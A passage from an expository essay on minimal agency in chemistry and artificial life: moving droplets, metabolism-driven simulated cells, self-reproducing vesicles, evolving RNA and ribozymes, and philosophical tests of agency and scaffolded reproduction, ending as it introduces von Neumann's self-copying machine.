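The reaction also runs faster in more alkaline water. If the water on one side of the droplet is more alkaline, that side becomes the front, and the droplet moves up the pH gradient.

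Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, sorts moving droplets by what drives them. Some have no chemical reaction and move only while a gradient in their surroundings makes their surface tension uneven. Hanczyc compares these to a ball rolling down a hill. The nitrobenzene droplet carries its own fuel and creates its own gradient, so it can also move through uniform water. Other droplets carry a catalyst and take their fuel from outside. They could in principle keep moving as long as someone supplied fuel and removed the waste.

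In 1892 the zoologist Otto Bütschli published a description of an artificial amoeba made from potash and olive oil, and Hanczyc has repeated the experiment with wood ash.

### Mazes, pairs and trails

Lagzi and colleagues (2010) used a droplet with no reaction, made of dichloromethane and 2-hexyldecanoic acid. They placed it in a flat maze with a chemical at the exit, which spread through the corridors and created a pH gradient. The droplet followed the steepest gradient and left the maze by the shortest path. Hanczyc's group later made decanol droplets that follow salt gradients. These crossed a more complicated maze, followed the stronger of two gradients, reversed direction repeatedly, and carried a reactive chemical to a destination and released it there.

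The droplet doesn't have to explore the maze, as a rat would, because the chemical spreads into every corridor. By the time the droplet reaches a junction, the gradient already points towards the exit. Hanczyc notes that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can also get through a maze, but it does so by first growing along many paths and then reinforcing the one that works.

Other experiments used droplets that carry fuel. One kind ran on an unpurified mixture of products from hydrogen cyanide, meant to resemble the chemistry of the early Earth, and could also follow gradients. When Hanczyc's group put two droplets in a dish, small ones, but not larger ones, tended to stay close together for the first 20 minutes. The intervals between a single droplet's stops and starts followed a power law, which Hanczyc takes as evidence of memory. The memory may lie in the chemicals the droplet leaves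 in the water rather than inside the droplet.

### Whether droplets are models of cognition

Hanczyc and Takashi Ikegami argued in 2010 that a droplet has a primitive form of sensorimotor coupling, in which its surface senses the surrounding chemistry and its internal flow acts as a motor. They also compared its organisation to autopoiesis. Hanczyc has since suggested that droplets can form a basis for cognitive systems.

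The philosopher Patrick McGivern turned this into a dilemma in 2019, using Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's account of simple models. On their account, a crude computer model of a fluid explains real fluids because it shares the features that make anything flow. The model is itself a case of flow as well as a depiction of it. McGivern reasons that if droplets explain cognition in this way, they must have some cognition themselves, and if they have none, they can't be useful models of it.

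Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, reject both options. They define cognition by what it does for an organism, which is to couple sensing to movement to meet its existential needs, and they find nothing like this in a droplet. They cite Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno, who argue that the droplet's internal flow produces the movement but the gradient outside fixes its direction. A bacterium's movement, by contrast, comes from the same organisation that keeps the bacterium alive.

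Brancazio and Meyer's best example is how slime moulds and droplets respond to their own trails. Slime moulds avoid crossing the slime they leave behind, which saves them from searching the same ground twice, but they stop avoiding it when no unexplored ground remains. Droplets also avoid their own trails, but they can't adjust this behaviour, and it serves no need of theirs.

Brancazio and Meyer still think droplets are useful to cognitive science, in the way that Randall Beer's simulated agents are. One of these agents could tell circles from diamonds using a small neural network with no built-in detector for either shape. A simple system like this can show that a behaviour doesn't require the inner machinery people had assumed. This answers McGivern's dilemma, since a model can refute an assumption about cognition without having any cognition.

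Egbert (2021) is more favourable to droplets, treating the surface reaction, the flow it causes and the resulting motion as a single precarious process that tends to carry itself to places where the reaction runs faster. In *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) call this kind of process "viability-based behaviour", in which a simple entity changes its surroundings in response to its own health. They propose that the forerunners of the first organisms may have behaved this way before life began.

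The disagreement is partly about what the individual is. A drop of nitrobenzene is still a drop of nitrobenzene when it stops moving, so the movement does nothing to maintain it. But the circulating flow exists only while the reaction continues. If the flow is the individual, moving away from the waste does help to maintain it. That would satisfy the lenient criterion of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which requires only that the movement contribute to self-maintenance.

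The droplet's movement toward alkaline water wouldn't satisfy Di Paolo's criterion of adaptivity. According to Hanczyc, a droplet stops moving either because waste has slowed the reaction or because the fuel has run out. Moving to more alkaline water helps with the first problem, but it should make the fuel run out sooner by speeding up the reaction. The droplet heads for alkaline water either way, so nothing in it registers which problem it faces. The maze droplets have no reaction to sustain, so even Egbert's argument doesn't cover them.

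### A cell that moves when it is doing badly

It is hard to modify an oil droplet so that its movement depends on its own condition. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) built this dependence into a simulated cell in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. Since the late 1960s, most biologists had assumed that bacteria do this with dedicated sensors, regardless of the current state of their metabolism.

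The simulated cell has a position, a heading and a set of internal chemical concentrations. The main chemicals are an energy source, a building material and a catalyst. The catalyst uses the first two to make more of itself, and leaves some low-energy waste. It also decays, so a cell without supplies gradually loses its metabolism. The energy source and building material enter the cell at rates that depend on how much of each is outside it.

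The cell moves in two ways, both modelled on real bacteria. It runs in a straight line by default, but at each step it may tumble, staying in place and turning to face a random direction. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the concentration of the catalyst, and this is the cell's only control over where it goes.

In a poor area the catalyst is scarce, so the cell tumbles rarely and travels far. In a rich area the catalyst builds up, and the cell tumbles so often that it barely moves. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy "selective stopping". Cells that wander into a rich area stay there, though none heads up the gradient. When 100 cells start evenly spaced on a square 200 units wide, they gather around the food.

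Steering by metabolism has an advantage over a dedicated sensor when the effect of a chemical changes. In one experiment, Egbert and colleagues put two kinds of food in different corners, and the cells collected at both. Halfway through, they added a substance that prevented the cells from using one of the foods. The cells left that corner and stayed in the other. A cell with a sensor for the blocked food would have stayed with it, because the food was still there.

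When food was spread evenly and a poison was concentrated in one place, the cells moved away from the poison, although they had no built-in way to detect it. The poison lowered their catalyst level, which made them run. The same mechanism would work for a poison that neither the cells nor their ancestors had encountered.

Two further experiments show how the metabolism combines influences. In one, cells could use a food on the right of the square only after picking up another ingredient from a strip on the left. Only cells that had visited the strip began to gather at the food. In the other experiment, two resources increased in perpendicular directions and a poison was strongest in one place, so no single concentration determined where a cell should settle. Over 50 runs with 100 cells each, the cells gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to keep going. Egbert and colleagues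 also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell that steers by its metabolism would approach the mixture but not either chemical by itself, whereas a cell with sensors would need special machinery to treat the mixture differently.

This way of steering has drawbacks. When Egbert and colleagues spread a second food everywhere at a moderate concentration, the cells mostly stayed where they were instead of moving to a richer source nearby. A cell that responds only to its metabolism also can't react to a poison until the poison has begun to harm it. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their metabolism, and found situations in which each kind fails to prolong its life. A simple switch between the two mechanisms was enough to combine them.

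The model comes close to adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense, but its tumbling rule can't distinguish getting better from getting worse, because it depends on how much catalyst there is, not on whether the amount is rising or falling. A starved cell that has just entered a rich area may therefore run straight out again. Egbert and colleagues report that adding one more reactant to the metabolism is enough to turn selective stopping into true gradient-climbing, which does respond to change. *Behavioral metabolution*, by the same three researchers, describes this link between metabolism and movement as an on-the-spot evaluation of whatever the cell has just encountered. Egbert's doctoral thesis, *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, reduces it to a rule of thumb that begins "If I am healthy now, keep doing the same".

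### Viable, precarious and beyond saving

These simulations show cells doing what is good for them, without deriving what "good" means. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, wanted to derive it. They looked for the point at which a cell, though still alive, can no longer keep itself going under present conditions. They rejected limits imposed by a modeller, and also limits at which the cell bursts or vanishes, because it is past saving long before then.

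Their model has two quantities. A is the concentration of autocatalyst, a stand-in for the whole metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A and one of F combine to form three units of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A decays. With the constants they chose,

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is growth, the second the reverse reaction and the third decay.

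If F stays at 1.4, A remains constant at three values: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. If a cell starts with A above 1.76, A settles at 7.57 and the cell survives. If it starts below 1.76, A falls to 0 and the cell dies. When F is below about 1.09, every cell eventually dies unless it gets more food, however much A it starts with.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into three regions:

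- In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are.
- In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless its surroundings change.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive but no change outside can save it, for example because its membrane can't let food in fast enough.

The boundary between viable and precarious comes from the reactions themselves. Nobody has to decide that 1.76 is a dangerous level.

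They then define a "normative field", which assigns to every precarious state the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. The increase is small for a cell with plenty of catalyst and large for one that is nearly exhausted. This supplies the degrees of better and worse that Di Paolo found missing from autopoiesis. A behaviour follows the norm if it changes the food supply in the direction the field requires.

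### Two cells on the same slope

In one version of the model, the cell climbs a food gradient perfectly. The food concentration F is 2 exp(−x²) at a distance x from a central peak, and the cell moves towards the peak at a speed of 0.1x.

Take a cell with A = 3 at a place where F = 1. Growth adds 4.5 per unit of time, the reverse reaction removes about 2.0 and decay removes 3, so A is falling by about 0.5. If the cell stays where it is, it will die. If it climbs, the equations give this:

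| Time | Food F | Catalyst A | Rate of change of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.81 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.74 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 2.79 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.99 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 4.37 | +2.42 |

The cell keeps weakening after it sets off because the food is not yet rich enough. Just after time 1, it enters the viable region and begins to recover. It would now survive even if it stopped climbing. If it continues to the peak, A settles at about 12.2.

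A second cell starts at the same place and climbs at the same speed, but with A = 2. At time 2 it too has reached food at 1.26, but its catalyst has fallen to about 1.01. Even at the peak, a cell needs more than 1.09 of catalyst to recover, so this one will die. It followed the norm throughout, since every movement brought it more food. Barandiaran and Egbert call such states "futile", and those from which behaviour can still rescue the cell "adaptive".

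In a more realistic version, the cell runs and tumbles and sometimes misjudges whether the food is increasing. One of these cells wandered away from the peak, turned back, reached the viable region, left it and finally returned to stay. It makes sense to call its detours mistakes because they took it down the food gradient and it could recover from them, which a glider can't do.

One could write a similar equation for a fire, which also makes more of itself from fuel, but few people think a fire ought to burn. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a single self-amplifying reaction may not amount to an individual, and say that their model addresses only the normative part of agency. They also call norms "virtual". The field shows what would happen under different conditions but doesn't affect the cell.

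A newer method, presented in *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026), divides all the states of a model into regions that lead to survival or to death. Its scope is wider because it can handle several interacting agents at once, but the modeller supplies the limits instead of deriving them, which Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to avoid.

### Whether value guides the movement

Barandiaran and Egbert concede that their simulated cell follows its norm "blindly". It responds to food, and in this model more food is always better. If the food turned poisonous, the norm would reverse, but the cell would keep moving toward it.

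This suggests a stricter standard, on which value guides a behaviour only if the system distinguishes better from worse as it acts, and acts as it does because of that difference. A behaviour that helps only by accident, or exists only because it helped the system's ancestors, does not qualify. A system can meet this standard without consciousness or representation. A person can feel vaguely uncomfortable and shift about until the feeling goes, without knowing what was wrong, and a much simpler version of that would be enough.

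Barandiaran and Egbert's cell falls short. Its metabolism establishes a norm, but the modellers added a separate mechanism to make it climb the food gradient. A norm can apply to a system that isn't sensitive to it. People can't feel high levels of radiation, for instance, even though they are very harmful. The cell responds to food, which is a useful proxy for what matters to it, but only a proxy.

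Another candidate is a system of metal beads in a shallow dish of oil under a very high voltage, studied by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and colleagues. It is not alive and has no metabolism, but the beads link up into a branching tree that repairs itself when damaged, bends around obstacles and sweeps back and forth, collecting electric charge from the surface of the oil. The tree tends to move towards states in which it dissipates energy faster. This is real gradient-following, and it is part of the same process that forms the tree. It is unclear whether the tree is an individual with a norm of its own, because its behaviour depends heavily on the voltage, the dish and the oil, and faster dissipation may preserve it only because of how the experimenters set up the system.

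The anthropologist Terrence Deacon's "autogen" has the opposite weakness. It is a hypothetical molecular system in which a set of catalysts produce one another, along with a by-product that assembles into a shell around them. The shell keeps the catalysts together, and if it breaks open near suitable raw materials, the catalysts make more of everything and a new shell forms. Catalysis and shell assembly each keep the other from running down, so there is a good case for calling the autogen an individual. But it only holds together and re-forms. It doesn't move towards better conditions or make finer distinctions among them, and the explanation of why its parts work in its favour depends on selection.

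So none of the three clearly meets the standard. We could instead accept a proxy such as food or energy flow, provided the system's own self-maintaining processes direct how it uses the proxy. This seems reasonable, since a shivering animal also relies on a proxy.

The best defence of simulated cells is that movement already depends on metabolism in the 2010 model, though not in the 2013 model. Barandiaran and Egbert themselves suggest changing the later model so that movement depends on A. In the 2010 model, the catalyst both keeps the metabolism going and controls tumbling, so when a food becomes useless or a poison appears, the cell's behaviour changes along with what is good for it. A cell that always climbed towards food would not adjust in this way.

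The reply only partly answers the criticism. Egbert and colleagues chose to make the catalyst increase tumbling. If they had made it decrease tumbling, the cells would have moved away from food and stayed where they starved. The same things would still have been good and bad for them, but nothing in their metabolism would have corrected the connection. In a real organism, natural selection presumably determines the direction of that connection. If relying on selection in this way disqualifies a behaviour, it probably disqualifies most animal behaviour too, so it seems better to require only that the organism's present condition controls what it does, however the connection arose. The 2010 cell meets that requirement, and the droplet at best meets it by luck.

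### What might count as a representation

In a droplet, the most likely candidate for a representation is the pattern of surface tension, which varies with the pH of the water. But this pattern also propels the droplet. It passes on an effect, as a gun's firing pin does, and there is no further step at which the droplet could use it as a sign of anything. The trail of waste is a slightly better candidate because it remains after the droplet has moved on. Still, the droplet avoids the trail through ordinary chemistry, and it should also avoid waste that an experimenter had poured into the dish.

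In the cell that steers by its metabolism, the candidate for a representation is the catalyst. Its concentration reflects how good the surroundings have been, but lags behind changes in them. A cell that has just left a rich area goes on tumbling for a while, as if the food were still there. On a lenient view such as Bechtel's, one could call the concentration an outdated representation of the surroundings. But the catalyst is more like the fuel in a tank than the gauge that shows how much is left. We can explain everything the cell does by saying that the catalyst keeps the metabolism going and causes tumbling. Saying that the catalyst is also about food adds nothing, so by Ramsey's standard it isn't a representation.

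The running and tumbling version of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell has the strongest candidate for a representation. At each step, the program subtracts the food concentration a moment earlier from the current one and adds a small random error. If the result is zero or more, the cell runs; otherwise it normally tumbles. The result stands in for whether food is increasing, the cell's movement depends on it in that role, and the random error can make it wrong. However, the number exists only in the program, not as a chemical in the cell, and the metabolism doesn't affect it. The most plausible representation is therefore in a simulated cell that follows its norm blindly, and the cell whose own condition controls its movement works without one.

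## Vesicles and RNA molecules that reproduce: whether copying makes an agent

Maturana and Varela treated reproduction as secondary, but many researchers who study the origin of life think the core ability of life is to store and copy genetic information reliably, according to Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026). Copying could also be a source of goals independent of self-maintenance. If copies differ and pass on their differences, natural selection can fill a test tube with molecules that are very good at getting copied. Such a molecule looks as if it is trying to reproduce, but whether it is an agent depends on whether the molecule itself did the adapting.

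### Vesicles that release new vesicles

Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025), in *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, made tiny sacs, or vesicles, that reproduce without any biochemistry. They contain no DNA, RNA or protein. The Santa Fe Institute's *Brief* (2025) outlines how this works:

1. The researchers shone green light on a solution of simple carbon-based molecules.
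2. The light made these molecules join into larger ones called amphiphiles, which have parts that attract water and parts that repel it.
3. The amphiphiles gathered into sacs.
4. More amphiphiles formed inside the sacs, and did so faster than in the solution outside.
5. The growing imbalance across the membrane made the sacs eject "spores", which led to new vesicles.

Katla and colleagues investigated why the number of vesicles grew nonlinearly. A graph of the number over time is a straight line if a solution produces vesicles at a constant rate, but it can curve upwards if vesicles also give rise to other vesicles.

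It is less clear how much the new vesicles inherit. The Santa Fe Institute calls the offspring "slightly different". Sciworthy, a science news site, reports that the length of the amphiphile chains varies between generations and describes this as a form of heritable diversity. But chain length is heritable only if vesicles with unusually long chains tend to have offspring with unusually long chains. The ingredients are used up as the reaction continues, so later vesicles might have different chains whatever their parents were like.

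Animal breeders use a simple equation for this:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the average of the parents that reproduce and the average of the whole population, h² is the fraction of that difference that the offspring keep, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose RNA chains average 100 units across all the vesicles and 110 in those that reproduce. If h² is 0.3, the next generation will average 103. If h² is zero, it will average 100 however strongly selection favours long chains. Flames likewise multiply without evolving, because the colour of a flame lit from another candle depends on its own wax and wick.

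A vesicle makes material for its own membrane, which brings it closer to autopoiesis than a moving oil droplet is. It reproduces when material builds up until some of it comes out, and there is no sign that this helps the parent to last. No part of the vesicle detects the supply of ingredients. When they are plentiful it will presumably leave more offspring, but only because its contents build up faster.

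The abiotic vesicles reproduce with no stored description of what they are making. By contrast, DNA controls growth and division in SpudCell, a synthetic cell that Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues assembled entirely from non-living chemical components (University of Minnesota, *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, 2026). Nobody had achieved this before, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive*.

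### RNA that lost its genes

An RNA molecule is a strand of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and C pairs with G, so a strand can act as a template. If something lines up the matching nucleotides along it and joins them, they form a complementary strand, and copying the complement gives the original sequence again. A strand of 45 nucleotides can have any of 4⁴⁵ sequences, or about 10²⁷, and copying passes on whichever one it has. The vesicles' chain length, even if fully heritable, carries far less information, because it is little more than a single number.

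The virus Qβ, which infects bacteria, keeps its genes in RNA and copies them with an enzyme called a replicase. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group at the University of Illinois purified the replicase, so they could copy the viral RNA in a test tube without living cells. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

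Researchers put a little viral RNA into a tube with replicase and free nucleotides, left it for 20 minutes at 35 °C, and then moved a small sample into a fresh tube, repeating the transfer 74 times. They cut the time in each tube in stages from 20 minutes to 5, so that the strands that finished copying first would dominate the next tube. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, the full-length RNA had disappeared. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83% of the original genome.

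Mills and colleagues put the molecular weight of the final strand at about 170,000, or roughly 500 nucleotides. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* describes a variant that shrank from 3,300 nucleotides to 470, just enough to bind the replicase and be copied. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA went from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 in 74 generations, but that would be a 95% loss, so the figure of 218 probably belongs to a different variant.

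The replicase built the new RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original. Since each new strand was 17% as long, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). Mills and colleagues point out that the strands were not broken pieces of the viral RNA, since the replicase can't finish copying random fragments of it. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. Spiegelman's group also repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original did.

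### RNA that copies RNA

Mills and colleagues called their RNA self-duplicating because the template determined the product. The same enzyme copied whichever of two viral RNAs it was given. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* denies that the RNA replicated itself, because the enzyme did the copying.

Some RNA strands, called ribozymes, can speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do. Cells need proteins to copy DNA and need DNA to make useful proteins, so it is hard to explain how this system began. The RNA world hypothesis suggests that early life used RNA both to store genetic information and to speed up reactions. The hypothesis would be much more convincing if someone could make a ribozyme that copies itself, and *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* describes steady progress towards one. In 2001, the best ribozyme could extend a strand by up to 14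 nucleotides. By 2013, one could build a strand of over 200 nucleotides, longer than the ribozyme itself, but it still couldn't copy its own sequence.

One obstacle is that a new strand sticks to its template. Separating the two can take nearly boiling water, which destroys RNA, and the separated strands rejoin before a ribozyme has time to copy them. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025), in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, got around this by supplying nucleotides already joined in threes, called triplets. They separated the strands with acid and heat, neutralised the acid, and froze the mixture. The triplets stuck to the single strands and kept them apart, and the ribozyme then joined the triplets in the ice. Repeating the cycle let a ribozyme copy a 29-nucleotide fragment of itself exponentially, by a factor of up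 to 1.26 per cycle.

Another of their experiments began with random sequences of a fixed length. Over 40 cycles, the full-length strands declined and shorter ones took over because they were quicker to copy, as in Spiegelman's tubes. The shorter strands increased by a factor of about 1.3 per cycle.

*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, a ribozyme of only 45 nucleotides evolved from random sequences. Copying itself is difficult because a ribozyme must be folded to work, but a template must be unfolded. In any batch, some QT45 strands fold and do the copying, while others stay unfolded and can serve as templates. In one reaction, QT45 made its complement from a mixture of all 64 triplets. In a separate reaction, it used the complement as a template to make QT45 from selected triplets and one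 six-nucleotide piece. Each reaction took 72 days in ice and had a yield of about 0.2%.

Gianni and colleagues don't claim that this is self-sustaining. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days in standard conditions, so about a third of it would decay in 72 days, far more than the reaction replaces. QT45 also gets only about 94% of nucleotides right when making its complement, and just 10.9% of the full-length complements were perfect. In the researchers' model, if a population copied itself at this accuracy, fewer than 0.5% of the strands would still work. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, about 12% would work. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* that no ribozyme of this kind can yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

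### Strands and their lineage

An RNA strand in Spiegelman's tubes does nothing to improve its chances of being copied. Its sequence determines how well the replicase binds to it and how long copying takes, and the sequence stays the same when copying goes badly. It doesn't maintain itself either. Mills and colleagues froze samples during the experiment and could restart copying from any of them. The frozen strands stayed intact without doing anything, so they weren't precarious.

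The lineage, meaning the whole succession of strands and their copies, did change to suit its conditions. A simple example shows how this can happen without any strand detecting anything. Suppose that in the time allowed in each tube, every long strand becomes 4 strands and every short strand becomes 16. The first tube contains one short strand for every million long ones. Moving a sample to the next tube reduces both kinds equally, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The ratio of short to long therefore quadruples with each transfer:

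short/long after n transfers = (16/4)ⁿ / 1,000,000

| Transfers | Share of short strands | Average copies per strand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 6% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 51% | 10.1 |
| 12 | 94% | 15.3 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 16.0 |

Each long strand always becomes 4 strands and each short one always becomes 16, so the strands are not learning to copy faster, though someone who measured only the last column might think they were.

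There is a general rule behind the table. Let w be the number of copies a strand leaves and w̄ the average of w over the population. Strands that leave w copies increase their share of the population by a factor of w/w̄, so the next average is the present average of w², divided by w̄. Subtracting w̄ gives the change:

Δw̄ = (average of w² − w̄²) / w̄ = variance of w / w̄

At the tenth transfer, the variance is about 36 and the average is 10.1, so the average should rise by about 3.5. It reaches 13.7 at the next transfer. The improvement depends only on how much the strands' copying rates differ, and it requires inheritance and variation but no sensing.

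Suppose that after 15 transfers the experimenters add a chemical that hampers short strands, so that long strands leave twice as many copies as short ones. Ten transfers later, long strands make up nearly half the population again. But if the long strands had already disappeared, the lineage could recover only through a chance mutation. Selection in the tube acts on existing differences and doesn't preserve strands for possible later use. Spiegelman's RNA lost the genes for its own replicase while the experimenters were supplying replicase, and the lineage would have stopped reproducing without that supply.

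*A Matter of Time* includes anticipation in its definition of agency. On its account, a system that acts to stay viable may be goal-directed, but it is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. The RNA lineage clearly fails this test. It also seems not to meet Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality, because the population's only boundary is the tube an experimenter put it in.

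### Whether the agent is the organism or selection

Biologists often describe evolution in the language of agency. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of doing this. The first treats something that has evolved, usually an organism but sometimes a gene, as an agent whose goal is to survive or leave descendants. An example would be "The strand is short so that it gets copied quickly." The second treats natural selection itself, often under the name of Mother Nature, as an agent that "chooses" some variants over others, as in "Selection was looking for a short strand."

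Okasha thinks it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and digestion work together like this. An animal loses some of this unity if one of its genes spreads by harming the rest of it. A strand of RNA has unity of purpose almost by default, because it has so few traits that could conflict, so it is harmless to say what its recognition sequence is for. But a hawk also does different things in different circumstances, and attributing a goal to it helps us predict which. Attributing a goal to a strand doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the chemistry of copying.

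Okasha is more sceptical about treating selection as an agent. An agent that chose the fastest copiers would presumably make the population copy faster, and selection does so in the two-variant example. But that example assumes a strand's copying rate doesn't depend on the strands around it, and often it does. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes an experiment with "host" RNA that carries the gene for a replicase. A mixture of molecules from *E. coli* uses the gene to make the enzyme. "Parasitic" RNA then appears spontaneously. It lacks a working copy of the gene, but the hosts' replicase copies it anyway.

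Suppose that a fraction h of the strands are hosts, and that in each round a host becomes 1 + 4h strands and a parasite 1 + 8h. Both multiply faster when hosts are more common, because hosts supply the replicase, but parasites always multiply faster than hosts. If the population starts with 90% hosts, each strand becomes 5.0 strands on average. After five rounds, the average has fallen to 3.4 and hosts make up about 36% of the population. After eight rounds, the average is 2.1, and it continues to fall towards 1, at which point nothing multiplies. Selection favours the faster copier in every round, but this makes hosts rarer and so slows copying for all strands. In the real experiment the RNA was inside droplets of water in oil, which limits the damage because a parasite can use only the replicase in its own droplet.

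Ribozymes will have the same problem. One QT45 strand copies another, so a strand that copies well helps its neighbours, including defective ones, and benefits only if its neighbours are relatives.

### What would change if actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues propose a more exact test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A plumber who wanted to block the wider pipe would choose a larger rock.

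The test uses a diagram of causes and effects with two levels. The lower level contains ordinary variables, such as what the system does and what happens as a result. The upper level contains the mechanisms, which are the rules that set the value of each ordinary variable. Applying the test means changing the mechanism that leads from the action to the result and checking whether the mechanism that produces the action changes too. In the plumber's case it does, because the plumber's choice depends on what the rock would do in the pipe.

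The closest an RNA strand comes to acting is folding so that it presents its recognition sequence, which leads the replicase to copy it. If a chemist replaces the replicase with one that recognises a different sequence, the strand folds exactly as before even though nothing copies it. It therefore fails the test, as the rock does.

The lineage does better because, if a few strands carry the new sequence, their descendants will take over within several transfers, and most strands will then fold in a way that works with the new enzyme. The ethidium bromide experiment was close to a real version of this test. The experimenters changed the copying conditions, and the strands that were common 25 transfers later differed from those at the start.

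There are still reasons to hesitate before calling the lineage an agent. It responds only after some strands have left more copies than others, and only if suitable variants exist. The "behaviour" that changes is also a statistic, since no single strand changed how it folded. The test also depends on what one includes in the system. If one includes its evolutionary history, even a single strand passes in a sense, because a different enzyme in its ancestors' tubes would have led to a different strand. But a key would pass in the same way if one included the locksmith. For minimal agency, it seems better to consider the individual as it is now, in which case the RNA strand isn't an agent. The lineage has some of an agent's responsiveness, but it isn't an individual with a norm of its own.

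### Reproducing with borrowed machinery

Self-reproduction is also a matter of degree, since most of these molecules need something else to copy them. Bagiński (2026), in *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a classification by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Simple reproducers can reproduce by themselves and don't consist of smaller things that can. Collective reproducers can also reproduce by themselves, but they do consist of such things. Scaffolded reproducers rely on reproductive machinery that isn't their own. Godfrey-Smith describes these as idealised types and expects many real cases to fall between them. The cases here fit roughly like this:

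| Reproducer | What makes the copy | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its own machinery | Simple |
| Animal | Its cells, which can themselves reproduce | Collective |
| Virus | The machinery of the cell it infects | Scaffolded |
| Spiegelman's RNA | Replicase from the experimenters | Scaffolded |
| Parasitic RNA | Replicase from a host RNA's gene | Scaffolded |
| Abiotic vesicle | Its own growth, with light and ingredients from outside | Close to simple |
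| QT45 | Another QT45 strand, with triplets and ice from outside | Between simple and scaffolded |

Bagiński then extends the idea to agents. A scaffolded agent would be something that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that isn't its own. This shouldn't include everyone who uses a tool. A person who needs a hammer can go and look for one, and has hands and a brain that can use many other things for other goals, whereas a virus drifts until it meets the right kind of cell. Bagiński suggests that a scaffolded agent is like a goal that needs one specific sort of machinery, the counterpart of an agent that has all the machinery but needs someone to give it a goal. Another possible example is a goal in a person's mind, which takes over the person's ability to plan for a while until another goal replaces it.

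Bagiński is unsure whether such things should be called agents and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a less committal term. This caution seems right, because extending the idea from reproduction to agency requires a further assumption. We can observe a virus reproducing and then ask whose machinery it used, but to call it a scaffolded agent we must already have decided that it has a goal. If fitting into machinery that produces a certain result were enough, a door handle would be a scaffolded agent whose goal is to open the door. The handle's purpose comes from a designer and the virus's apparent purpose comes from selection, but neither object does anything to achieve that purpose while inactive.

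Some viruses are harder to dismiss as agents once they are inside a cell. The virus lambda, which infects *E. coli*, can multiply at once and burst the cell, or it can insert its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and stay there while the bacterium divides. It is more likely to stay when several viruses have entered the same cell. If something later damages the cell's DNA badly, the virus cuts itself out of the chromosome and multiplies. An individual virus therefore does different things in different conditions, and its own genes control the switch, although the cell's machinery has to read them. This makes lambda a much better candidate for a scaffolded agent than a strand in Spiegelman's tubes. But the switch responds to damage in the cell, not to how well the virus itself is doing, and leaving a damaged cell succeeds by producing more viruses and does nothing to keep the original one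 in existence.

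## Self-copying programs: whether reproduction needs a description of oneself

An RNA strand can be its own template because its parts lie in a line, where other molecules can match them one by one. A machine with parts packed inside it is much harder to copy this way. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could reproduce by carrying a description of itself. If all reproduction needs a description, everything that reproduces may contain a representation of itself, though not of the world. Computer programs are a convenient test case because some copy themselves from a description and others copy themselves without one.

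### Von Neumann's machine

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. A machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes, because it has to contain both a plan of the product and the means of carrying it out. One would therefore expect machines that build machines to get simpler with each generation. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann argued that machines could instead do the same as living things.

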